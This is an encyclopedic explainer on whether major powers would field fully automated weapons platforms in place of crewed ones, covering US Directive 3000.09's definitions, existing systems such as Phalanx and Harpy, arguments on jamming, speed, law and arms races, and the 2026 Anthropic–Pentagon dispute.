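# Fully automated weapons platforms: whether major powers would field them instead of crewed systems

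## What a fully automated weapons platform is

A fully automated weapons platform is a military vehicle, such as an aircraft, ship, submarine or tank, that has nobody aboard and can complete a combat mission, including selecting and attacking targets, without a person directing each step. A platform carries sensors or weapons and normally returns to be used again, unlike a munition such as a missile or shell, which is destroyed when it strikes. Armed forces already own many weapons that attack without a person approving the particular target, and many uncrewed vehicles. It is much less clear whether they would combine the two and then give up the crewed aircraft, ships and ground vehicles that now do the same work.

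People who argue about these machines often treat three independent choices as one. A military can remove the crew from the vehicle, the remote operator from the controls, or people from the decision to attack a particular target.

### One patrol aircraft, changed three times

An armed patrol aircraft might watch a strait for enemy missile boats. Two pilots fly it, and a few specialists work the radar and cameras. When a contact looks hostile, the crew compare it with what they know of the local shipping and call headquarters if they can. The mission commander then decides whether to fire.

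Now the air force moves all of those people to a ground station and connects them to the aircraft by satellite. If the enemy shoots it down, no crew member dies or is captured. A new shift can take over mid-flight, so a patrol can last longer than any one crew could work. A person still studies the picture and decides whether to release the missile. But if the enemy jams the data link, nobody can fly the aircraft or fire its weapons.

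At the next level of automation, the operator no longer flies the aircraft. Software holds the course, steers around weather, distinguishes ferries from warships and brings the aircraft home, so one person can supervise several aircraft. When the software detects a probable missile boat, it sends the operator a picture and waits for a decision on whether to attack. Jamming this link prevents the aircraft from attacking, but it can still search and land by itself.

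When people are removed from the attack decision, an officer sets the terms before take-off, such as an area of water, a six-hour period and a class of vessel. The aircraft then fires at any vessel that meets those terms. The officer has still made a serious decision, but it was about a type of target in a given area, and nobody considers the particular vessel the aircraft attacks. Jamming its communications no longer prevents the attack, and neither does a ceasefire that takes effect during the flight, unless the news can reach the aircraft.

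Militaries do not have to follow that order. A warship with hundreds of sailors aboard can let its guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, without a person making the firing decision. A remotely piloted armed drone has nobody aboard, but a person decides when it fires. Human Rights Watch (2023) therefore classed such drones as semi-autonomous weapons in a review of American policy.

### The American definitions

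*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, says the official wording scholars cite most often comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 policy, noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the directive was its first major update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, but the department appears not to have published one. Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) still treats the 2023 text as the American position.

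The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of them, for engagement. The definition does not depend on where people sit, who steers or how sophisticated the software is. If operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon is "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous.

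A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may still search for, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot, and home in at the end. Some Ukrainian drones use this final homing to finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator.

The classification depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. The patrol aircraft is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon if an officer sends it after three missile boats that left harbour that morning, but an autonomous weapon if the officer sends it, with the same software, after any boat of that class. The department treats a weapon that has both modes as autonomous when it decides which weapons need senior approval.

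*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* records that the Department of Defense replaced "human operator" with "operator" in the directive's definitions. The change is less alarming than it looks, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The central rule is that the design of a weapon must leave the people who command and operate it able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department never defines "appropriate", and it sets no minimum such as a person's approval for every shot. An officer can exercise the judgment early, by deciding that a given weapon is lawful and sensible to use in a given area, for a given time, against a given kind of target. The directive then puts conditions around that decision:

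- Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system and switch its functions on and off.
- Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

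In a letter to the defense secretary objecting to a hasty revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) also singled out limits on where a weapon may operate and the ability to end its use.

The directive sets a design standard and an approval procedure. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and a fully automated patrol aircraft could in principle be approved. Human Rights Watch wanted stronger rules because it considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems these weapons raise. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told the podcast host Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that it governs how the military develops and fields weapons. He said people stay involved in decisions to use force because of the law of war and related Pentagon guidance, which include duties to distinguish combatants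 from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Those duties bind commanders whatever weapon they use.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and journalists more often talk about "the loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that attack. In the strait, an officer would press a key for each boat. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The officer would see a thirty-second countdown and could cancel it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time, and the officer would learn what happened when the aircraft landed.

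The boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop is blurry because it depends on whether a person can intervene in time. A sailor with a hand on the override may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake. If a distant aircraft loses its data link, its supervisor is out of the loop, unless the aircraft's designers made it hold fire whenever the link drops. Horowitz told Schneider that effective autonomous weapons generally will not have data links at all, in which case only the person who launched them has any influence.

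The directive's policy on human judgment does not use the phrase "in the loop". Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that senior American officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, but that this is not official policy. Pentagon spokespeople use the phrase anyway. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an official promised a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official's wording does not make clear whether a single shot is a critical operational decision. The official added that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets, which is hard to reconcile with the navy's own guns unless "AI" excludes the older kind of software they use.

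### Weapons that already attack without case-by-case approval

About 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, by Horowitz's count. Nearly all of these weapons work within tight limits.

**Phalanx** is a radar-directed Gatling gun mounted on a warship's deck. If more missiles are coming in than people can handle, an operator switches on its automatic mode, and the gun then finds, tracks and fires at them without further orders. In that mode it may attack anything its radar and software classify as an incoming threat to the ship. Its range is only a couple of kilometres, which a missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers in about seven seconds, so each engagement is short and close to the ship.

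**Aegis**, the combat system of American destroyers and cruisers, does a similar job at much longer range. It connects powerful radars to interceptor missiles. In automatic mode, it fires at aircraft and missiles that match criteria preset by the crew, such as speed, height and heading. Its interceptors reach tens of kilometres or more, and an engagement can last minutes. The longer range gives the crew more time to interrupt, but it also puts more harmless aircraft within reach. Crews therefore use the mode only for attacks too fast or too dense for people to manage, and it runs until they switch it off.

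Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries have not used automated air-defence modes widely in actual conflicts, and he called this a "very narrow domain" of machine control. Accidents have still happened. In 2003 the Patriot, a land-based American air-defence system, was involved in fratricides, meaning attacks on friendly forces. The US Department of Defense exempts similar defensive uses from senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, provided that they target objects and not people. The exemption also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels already on operations.

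**Harpy**, an Israeli loitering munition, fits this picture less well, because it is an offensive weapon and nobody supervises it. Its users launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there, for hours if necessary, until it detects a signal from the right kind of radar, then dives onto that radar. It can attack only radars that are transmitting, but it can search a wide area for them, and its users need not know beforehand which radar it will hit or whether there is one.

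Horowitz classes an ordinary radar-homing missile as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target. In his example, a pilot believes that a particular radar is a lawful target and fires at it. Partway through the flight, the missile turns on its seeker, finds the radar and destroys it. He conceded that the difference between this and a fully autonomous weapon can be small, since nobody controls the missile after launch and the radar may turn out to be on the roof of a school.

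Landmines are an exception to the claim that such weapons act only briefly. A mine can stay active for years and attacks whatever sets it off, but its reach is limited because it cannot move. The department excludes mines from the directive.

### Why the platform is the unit that matters

Phalanx can only hit targets within its range, and it can be switched off. Harpy has limited fuel and a single warhead, so it can make only one mistaken attack. Better sensors would not change that limit. Horowitz outlined a newer loitering munition that would fly to an area and run images through a classifier until it found a Russian tank. It would recognise far more than Harpy can, but it would still attack only once.

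Most of these limits don't apply to an automated patrol aircraft. It can cross the strait, attack one boat, look for another, fly home, rearm and go out again the next day. A fault in its software could recur with every missile it carries, and in every aircraft of the same type. It would also have to decide whether to follow a damaged boat into neutral waters, whether a fighter that has come close is about to shoot, and when to abandon the mission. A missile's designers can mostly ignore these decisions, which a crew makes as part of its job. A homing missile takes over the last part of that job, after someone has decided to fire, and a fully automated platform would take over the rest.

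The distinction also affects how to read procurement figures. A drone that destroys itself when it hits a trench is a munition, even if it looks like a small aeroplane. An army can buy a million of these drones without removing the crew from any tank, because in practice they compete with artillery shells and missiles.

### Whether such weapons exist yet

Whether and when major powers would field fully automated weapons platforms depends heavily on the definition, which can shift the date by decades. *Meaningful Human Command* says the field has no accepted test for whether a machine is a fully autonomous weapon, and treats autonomy as a spectrum. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls this lack of agreement a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

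Lundgren and Wood sort the competing definitions into a "standard" view and a "demanding" one. The standard view, which is the American one and which the Red Cross and many campaigners share in substance, is that a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself. On that view autonomous weapons have existed for decades, and Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar), missile interceptors and landmines as examples. Horowitz does not count anti-radiation missiles as autonomous. The disagreement stems from the directive, which has a separate clause for homing munitions and counts them as semi-autonomous if the user's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target. Lundgren and Wood also object that the standard view, taken literally, covers trained combat dogs and even human soldiers.

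In 2017, Britain's Ministry of Defence used a demanding definition, reserving the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It then said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Almost any military could have said the same under that definition. Lundgren and Wood suspect that a political aim shaped the definition, and note that the ministry softened it in 2022. They argue that a definition should be neutral about time, so that its wording alone doesn't determine whether such weapons exist.

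A group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on another wording in 2026, for lethal autonomous weapons only. It covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in, and whose attack "results in loss of life". The loss-of-life condition seems to exclude guns that shoot at missiles, but Lundgren and Wood argue that it includes them because falling debris can also kill people.

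| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Patrol aircraft that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2023 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2017 | Not covered | Not covered | Only if it understands the intent behind its orders |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| Fully automated platform | Not covered: a gun on a crewed ship | Not covered: a munition | Covered, if it can complete the mission |

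Some people already mean the last row when they say "autonomous weapon". Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, described such weapons as complete platforms, which excludes missiles. Horowitz complained that when the AI company Anthropic spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" during its dispute with the Pentagon, nobody knew what the phrase meant. "Fully automated platform" is narrower than the American term and requires much less than the British one did. The platform must be a vehicle that can do the whole job with nobody aboard, but it doesn't have to understand intent.

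### Replacement or addition

A navy that buys fifty uncrewed boats and keeps all its destroyers has expanded its fleet without reducing the number of sailors at sea. Similarly, collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters, add to an air force as long as it keeps buying the fighters. Moving pilots to a ground station replaces the crew aboard, but people still fly the aircraft and fire its weapons. In a full replacement, an air force would retire its crewed patrol aircraft, order no crewed successor, stop training crews, and send machines out alone with authority to attack.

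Full automation might also arrive gradually, without anyone announcing it. Scharre compares military automation to the car industry, where lane keeping and automatic braking arrived one at a time, long before any car without a steering wheel. Crews could stay aboard for years while software took over more and more of their work. It is harder to say whether the United States, China, Russia or another major power would ever take the remaining step of sending the platform without a crew, leaving the choice of targets to it, and keeping no crewed force in reserve to do the job.

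## The case for replacing crews with machines

The case for sending machines out alone to choose their own targets rests on four claims about people. A crew needs room, life support, rest and rescue, and limits how hard and how long the vehicle can work. If the crew moves to a ground station, the vehicle depends on a data link that an enemy can jam. A person who decides each attack is slower than software. Trained people are also scarce, so a force that needs at least one for every vehicle can grow only as fast as it can train them.

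Byrnes (2014), a US Air Force captain who flew armed drones, came close to accepting all four, at least for air combat. In *Nightfall*, he imagined a small uncrewed fighter called FQ-X and argued that no human pilot could beat it. If he was right, he wrote, it was hard to see why any country would want another crewed fighter, even at the same price.

Better-known advocates accept less of the argument. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has said that a fighter jet with a human in it "makes absolutely no sense", according to The Sociable. But he and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024) that the United States should keep its military AI "under human command". Schmidt has a financial interest in the subject, since he invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine.

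### Taking people out of the vehicle

Designers have to fit a cockpit, an oxygen supply and an ejection seat into a fighter, and bunks, galleys and weeks of food into a warship. The Nation (2023) cited this space for crews as one reason traditional weapons cost so much. The human body also limits manoeuvre. Trained pilots can withstand about nine times the force of gravity for a few seconds, and much less when the force pushes blood towards the head. Byrnes expected the uncrewed FQ-X to turn harder in both directions and so outmanoeuvre a crewed fighter at gun range. When an enemy shoots down a crewed aircraft, the air force may also have to risk more people to rescue the survivors.

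These are reasons to take people out of the vehicle, but not to remove the remote operator, who needs no room aboard and isn't subjected to the g-forces of sharp turns. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, said that cheap uncrewed systems "put fewer people in the line of fire" (quoted in Hinote and Ryan, 2024), but this is true of remotely operated drones as well as fully automated ones.

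Ukraine is a partial exception, because the operators of short-range drones work near the front. In an interview with Gardels in *AI & Drones*, Schmidt called the drone operator the highest-value target on the battlefield. An army could protect its operators by moving them further back, but only if its data links reach that far.

### Jamming

Schmidt told Gardels that enemies will cut a drone's communications link, and that the drone then "either becomes useless or finishes the engagement on its own". He expects every serious military to choose drones that can finish on their own. Byrnes argued that a stealthy fighter may be safer with its link switched off even when the link works, because an aircraft that transmits is easier to find.

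Jamming doesn't count against a crew, however, because pilots aboard an aircraft can see a target and fire at it without a working radio. Losing the link leaves an aircraft with no one in control only if the air force has already decided, for other reasons, not to put a crew aboard.

Drones can also respond to jamming without choosing their own targets. Some Ukrainian drones use terminal guidance to home in on a target, but this only finishes an attack that a person has begun, and Schmidt's sentence describes nothing more than that. A drone that loses communications can also fly home. In 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force, said this would be the default for collaborative combat aircraft, and admitted that it "takes them out of the fight". *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 article by Browne, Harp and two other air force officers, objected that this gives up the main reason for wanting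 autonomy. An enemy could send a whole formation home with a jammer, or disable it by shooting down the one crewed fighter that controls it.

So jamming is a reason to let machines select targets mainly where the link is likely to fail before an operator has found anything to attack. This claim is narrower than Schmidt's, but it probably covers much of what aircraft would have to do in a war between major powers, such as hunting for mobile missile launchers deep inside defended territory.

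### Speed

Byrnes built his argument on the work of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist. Boyd described air combat as a repeated cycle in which a pilot observes, orients, decides and acts. A pilot who completes the cycle faster forces the opponent to respond to a situation that has already changed. Byrnes wrote that people take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to a simple stimulus, and claimed that a machine could make millions of corrections in that time. He concluded that machines would inevitably outfly people.

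Speed directly affects the decision to attack in systems such as Phalanx, even with a crew aboard. But much of the speed Byrnes described is used for steering and aiming, so a person could authorise the fight and leave the flying to software.

Byrnes similarly suggested splitting an engagement into five phases (searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill) and setting a level of autonomy for each, so that the aircraft contacted its operator only when the moral question outweighed the tactical risk. He also considered letting the aircraft fire freely at uncrewed enemies but requiring an operator's consent to kill a person. Either arrangement needs a working link shortly before the shot, when a competent enemy would be jamming hardest. Speed and jamming together are therefore a stronger argument against requiring human approval than either is alone.

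Byrnes also argued, less convincingly, that a machine able to beat people at dogfighting, supposedly the most artistic part of air combat, would probably beat them at the simpler parts too. Dogfighting requires very fast geometric calculation but less interpretation than most military tasks. He conceded in a note that air-to-air combat is an "extremely sterile environment" compared with attacking targets on the ground. The patrol aircraft over the strait, by contrast, has slow targets and may have minutes to decide, but it has to distinguish a missile boat from a ferry. Deciding faster would help little unless a great many boats came at once.

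If China tried to land an army on Taiwan, the defenders would have to hit an enormous number of landing craft in a very short time. Milley and Schmidt argue that uncrewed systems might be the only effective way to do it.

### Scarce people

Pilots take years to train and lose their skills without practice. Byrnes pointed to the budget cuts of 2013, which grounded 17 American squadrons and did long-term damage to their readiness. He argued that a machine pilot could be stored unused without losing any skill. When a crewed fighter goes down, the pilot's experience may be lost as well, whereas FQ-X would pass on what it had learned to the other aircraft in the fight.

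Browne and colleagues describe the same attraction as reducing training to "a copy-and-paste operation". They agree that the air force should commit fully to autonomy if it is on a credible path to software that can do a fighter pilot's job, but they say it is not. One of Browne's three co-authors, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Byrnes, appears to be the captain who wrote *Nightfall*.

In August 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to field cheap autonomous systems in quantity. VOA reported her saying that China's greatest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." She proposed to counter it with large numbers of American machines. Her argument was for adding machines, not for retiring crewed ships. She did not propose abandoning restraint, and the next month the Belfer Center quoted her promising to remain "steadfast to our responsible and ethical approach"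 to autonomy.

Remote control alone doesn't solve a shortage of people. Schmidt (2025) observed in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* that a Ukrainian unit's power now depends on how many skilled drone operators it has, as well as on its ability to deploy drones at scale. To field more vehicles than operators, an army has to let each person supervise several. If those vehicles all find targets at once, the supervisor either delays the attacks or approves them with little scrutiny. Milley and Schmidt cited a press report that Israeli personnel using Lavender, a program that identifies suspected militants, spent just 20 seconds authorising each attack. An advocate of automation could conclude that the military may as well drop such approval because it adds delay and little judgment, while a critic could conclude that the military should attack fewer targets at a time.

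The essay *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that governments should be slower to cite uncrewed weapons as a reason for cutting troop numbers. Otherwise, it warns, they may plan unrealistically in peacetime and be shocked by the cost when war comes. This is mainly an objection to cutting troops too early, so an advocate of replacing crews could accept it and keep them until the machines were proven.

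### Sparing soldiers and civilians

The first moral argument for replacing crews is that it would protect soldiers. Schmidt told Gardels that Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, had said "we are very stupid people" if the first one through the door is a human and not a robot. A government that could send a machine ought to have a good reason for sending a young soldier instead. A remotely controlled machine would also protect the soldier.

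A more ambitious claim is that automation would protect civilians. Milley and Schmidt wrote that it "could prove essential to saving civilian lives", because more fighting will take place in cities, where small robots could replace some of the bombing and shelling. Schmidt made a similar argument to Gardels, contrasting artillery that flattens a city block with a cheap drone that flies through a single window. But he was describing drones "in the hands of trained operators", so his example supports precise weapons rather than automated ones.

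Removing the crew may still help civilians in one respect. Soldiers who fear for their lives may shoot at a car that fails to stop, while a commander can order an uncrewed vehicle to wait until someone fires at it. To argue that software should also decide when to fire, an advocate has to show that it would distinguish civilians from fighters at least as well as the person it replaced. Milley and Schmidt were cautious about the overall effect, and said civilian casualty rates in Gaza and Ukraine cast doubt on the idea that wars are becoming less deadly.

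A common objection is that nobody would be responsible if a machine killed people its commander never meant to harm. Byrnes agreed that blame would be hard to assign, but noted that the same is true with human crews. In 1994 American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and killed 26 people. The mistakes were spread across several crews and procedures, and nobody went to jail. The example weakens the contrast between people and machines, but it does not justify spreading responsibility further. Byrnes wanted the military to plan in advance who would answer for what autonomous aircraft did.

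### If one side automates

The arguments so far could persuade a military with no rivals, but the competitive argument applies even to governments that would rather keep a person in every decision. "The standard rules of the arms race apply," Byrnes wrote. Schmidt told Gardels about an "asymmetry of restraint": if one side's drones need a person to authorise every shot and the other side's don't, the more cautious side risks losing the war and its soldiers' lives. He doubted that democracies could keep requiring that authorisation for long.

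A simple game shows what this argument assumes. Two rival powers, A and B, each choose either to restrain themselves by requiring a person to approve each attack, or to automate. The illustrative numbers rank the outcomes for each power from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

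A does better by automating whether B restrains itself (4 instead of 3) or automates (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both automate and end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. Trust doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a power certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by automating.

The result depends on ranking automation by one side alone above restraint by both. Leaders might not rank them that way if they expected their own machines to start fights they didn't want, or expected the rival to copy them within a year. Swapping those two ranks produces an assurance game:

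| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best reply to restraint is restraint, and its best reply to automation is automation. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the numbers also measure how much each outcome is worth, and *p* is the probability that B restrains itself, then A should restrain itself when 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) is greater than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above one half. If being the only side to hold back is worth −7 instead of 1, *p* has to be above 0.9. Mutual restraint can therefore collapse because of a modest doubt about the other side, even when both sides prefer it to every other outcome.

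Advocates of automation tend to overlook a third possibility, that both sides might prefer mutual automation to mutual restraint if machines really do spare soldiers and civilians. Both would then automate willingly, and there would be no dilemma. Milley and Schmidt praised these benefits but also wanted Washington to press allies and adversaries to adopt strict controls, which suggests that they think some restraint is desirable and achievable.

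The competitive argument also doesn't establish that a country must copy a rival's autonomous weapons to respond to them. Byrnes wrote that crewed fleets would need autonomous fighters "(or a novel measure to counter them)" to survive. A better jammer or a cheap interceptor might be enough. But the advantage doesn't have to be real to start a race, because leaders act on the payoffs they believe in. Schmidt's warning concerns a permissive side that "is perceived as having the advantage".

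Schmidt draws a parallel with poison gas, which the powers had agreed before the First World War not to use, but which both sides used once one had begun. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States all held stocks of gas but did not use it against each other's troops, partly because each expected retaliation in kind. But a gas attack is hard to hide, whereas an aircraft that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. Its owner may be able to change one into the other with a software update, so a rival could rely on little except the owner's promise.

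## The case for keeping people aboard or in command

Opponents of full automation want different things. Some want a person to approve each attack, or at least to watch closely enough to stop it. They could accept a navy with no sailors at sea, as long as operators ashore made those decisions. Most official planners want a mixed force, in which uncrewed platforms add numbers and take the worst risks while crews lead, adapt and decide. These planners could accept machines that attack by themselves within limits, but not a navy without crews.

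### Situations nobody foresaw

Suppose an officer orders an uncrewed patrol aircraft to attack any missile boat it finds in the next six hours. Its software correctly identifies a boat that meets those terms, but the boat has stopped to pick up forty people from a sinking ferry. A crew would probably hold fire, even without instructions for this case. Better image recognition would not make the aircraft do the same. Either the officer has to anticipate the case when giving the order, or the software has to take the purpose of the order into account.

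Software can also give a confident wrong answer when it encounters something unlike its training data. An enemy has a strong incentive to cause such errors, for instance by fitting missile boats with false superstructures.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, worry most about what happens when two sides' autonomous weapons meet. Neither side can rehearse the encounter, because neither has the other's software. As an example, they cite a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other until one of the sellers stepped in. In the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, automatic circuit breakers halted the trading. Altmann and Sauer argue that people act as the circuit breakers in war, and that militaries lose this protection when they let weapons act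 faster than anyone can intervene. An exchange can also suspend trading for everyone at once, but nobody can halt two opposing air forces that way.

The computer scientist David Parnas raised a related problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023, *Texas National Security Review*) recounts his objections. Parnas pointed out that military software became dependable only because people kept repairing it in the field. The US military flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs, so the software would have to be "reliable when first used", and Parnas thought nobody knew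 how to build such a system.

Supporters of replacing crews can answer that people also do badly in unfamiliar situations, and that a machine doesn't have to be perfect. Horowitz told Schneider that the standard should be whether a weapon is at least as good as existing ones, and that commanders have strong reasons to insist on this because their lives may depend on it. Designers can also make a platform hold fire when its confidence is low. But this only works if the software can detect situations it can't handle, and the missile boat with survivors aboard would not have lowered its confidence at all.

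A good test of whether crews handle unforeseen situations better than software would give both the same missions against an opposing team free to invent tricks, and compare how much each one's performance dropped. Average error rates can't answer the question, because software might do better than crews in ordinary conditions and much worse in unusual ones. If the software held up as well as the crews against new tricks, unforeseen situations would be a much weaker reason to keep people aboard or in command.

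### Tasks that institutions have already made orderly

Lindsay thinks automation has a more basic problem than faulty code, and he expects it to work only where institutions have already made the task orderly. He borrows a distinction from economics between prediction, which is filling in missing information, and judgment, which is deciding what matters. A weather model can predict rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Machine learning has made prediction easier, but to be useful it still needs plenty of representative data and people who agree on what they want. Companies get both from stable institutions such as shared technical standards, contracts and courts. In war, the enemy hides and lies, and even people on the same side disagree about which targets and methods are acceptable.

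He goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning, and finds that war complicates all of them. Five of the eight show how differently they apply to Phalanx, the automatic gun on warships, and to the patrol aircraft:

| Condition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Patrol aircraft that selects its own targets |
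|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | A radar track comes in, and the gun fires or doesn't | Shipping patterns, orders, weather and politics all bear on the decision |
| Many past examples | The navy can generate them on test ranges | Few sea battles, and none against this enemy with these tactics |
| A clear goal and clear feedback | The missile reaches the ship or it doesn't | Sinking the boat may help the war effort or harm it |
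| Little need for background knowledge | Little | A great deal, to tell an attack from a rescue |
| A task that changes slowly | New missiles arrive over years | The enemy may change tactics within days |

Of the conditions AI needs, Lindsay thinks war most easily meets tolerance for error, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss. Another condition is that the task change slowly, and he notes the irony that AI will undermine it if it speeds up war, as its advocates hope. He concludes that fully autonomous robot armies "may be simply impossible", and that logistics, administration and intelligence analysis are better candidates for automation. He also expects enemies to disrupt the orderly conditions the software depends on, by corrupting its data or moving the fight to places it was not trained for.

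One of Lindsay's examples is out of date. He wrote that a ride-hailing company could automate its routes and billing but still needed a human driver in crowded streets. Waymo now carries passengers in several American cities without a driver, and Schneider put the case for autonomous weapons to Horowitz by comparing Waymo with a human driver. Lindsay could reply that streets have maps and traffic laws, and that few people try to make the cars crash. Still, more tasks count as orderly now than when he wrote.

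A commander can also reduce how much an automated weapon has to judge. If a navy closes a strait and warns that it will attack any vessel inside, an automated aircraft no longer has to distinguish ferries from missile boats. The officer who declares the zone has to make the difficult judgment instead, and the people harmed by a mistake are those who never heard the warning or couldn't leave. In a war for national survival, many governments might accept that risk.

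Lindsay's argument implies that automation should advance in air defence, in the open ocean and under water, but stall in cities. It also implies that automated weapons should need more people to maintain data and adapt software. Altmann and Sauer had already noted in 2017 that autonomous weapons were most advanced in the air and under water, where there is less clutter. Lindsay would be wrong if machines began to win street fights against an adapting enemy while needing fewer support staff. Even if he is right, his argument supports keeping tank crews and infantry more strongly than it supports keeping fighter pilots and submariners.

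### What the law asks, and who answers for mistakes

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software may be able to estimate how many civilians are near a boat, but judging the military value of sinking it is harder. A missile boat about to fire on a troopship may justify a serious risk to a nearby trawler, while the same boat heading home with a damaged engine may not. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer reported critics' view that machines cannot make such proportionality judgements or reliably tell fighters from civilians, and will not be able to for the foreseeable future, which would make their use illegal. Machines have since become much better at recognising objects, so the objection about proportionality is now stronger than the one about telling fighters from civilians.

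Advocates of automation reply that the law has never required a fresh judgment for every shot. A commander who orders an artillery barrage weighs the likely harm beforehand, and can do the same before launching an autonomous aircraft. This seems right, but a shell lands within a minute or so, whereas the patrol aircraft may attack six hours after the officer last considered the facts. The legal argument therefore counts mainly against long missions over wide areas where civilians come and go. Armed forces could test it by having commanders forecast the civilian harm from each mission and comparing these forecasts with what happened. An early judgment would be enough if the forecasts were accurate, but someone would have to keep judging during the mission if they became much worse with each hour of flight.

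The law also has to deal with mistaken attacks, and as Altmann and Sauer put it, a court martial cannot try a machine. Horowitz answers that a responsible person would still have to activate a swarm of drones, and would be accountable if something went wrong. An army can write that rule, but a court may not convict an officer who followed the manual and used an approved weapon that then did something no one expected, because criminal law usually requires intent or at least recklessness. Crewed forces have the same problem, as the Black Hawk shootdown showed, and automation could make mistakes easier to trace, since a machine can record everything it sensed and did. After a serious mistake, the evidence to look for is whether investigators can name a person who made a bad decision and whether that person suffers any consequence.

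Some critics hold that letting an algorithm decide to kill someone violates human dignity, even if the machine never makes mistakes, because nothing capable of moral understanding has considered the person's life. Horowitz finds the ethical arguments unpersuasive if a human remains responsible and the weapon hits its target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old would. No test can settle this disagreement. The dignity objection doesn't apply to attacks on uncrewed vehicles, so a government that accepted it could still let its machines fight other machines.

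### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 some of these arguments became part of a contract dispute. Anthropic supplied its AI model, Claude, for classified work at the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, but refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that without proper oversight nobody could rely on such weapons to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today".

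Both reasons are about the present. Amodei conceded that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Altmann and Sauer, by contrast, wanted a treaty banning such weapons. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) still held that the risks outweighed the military benefits.

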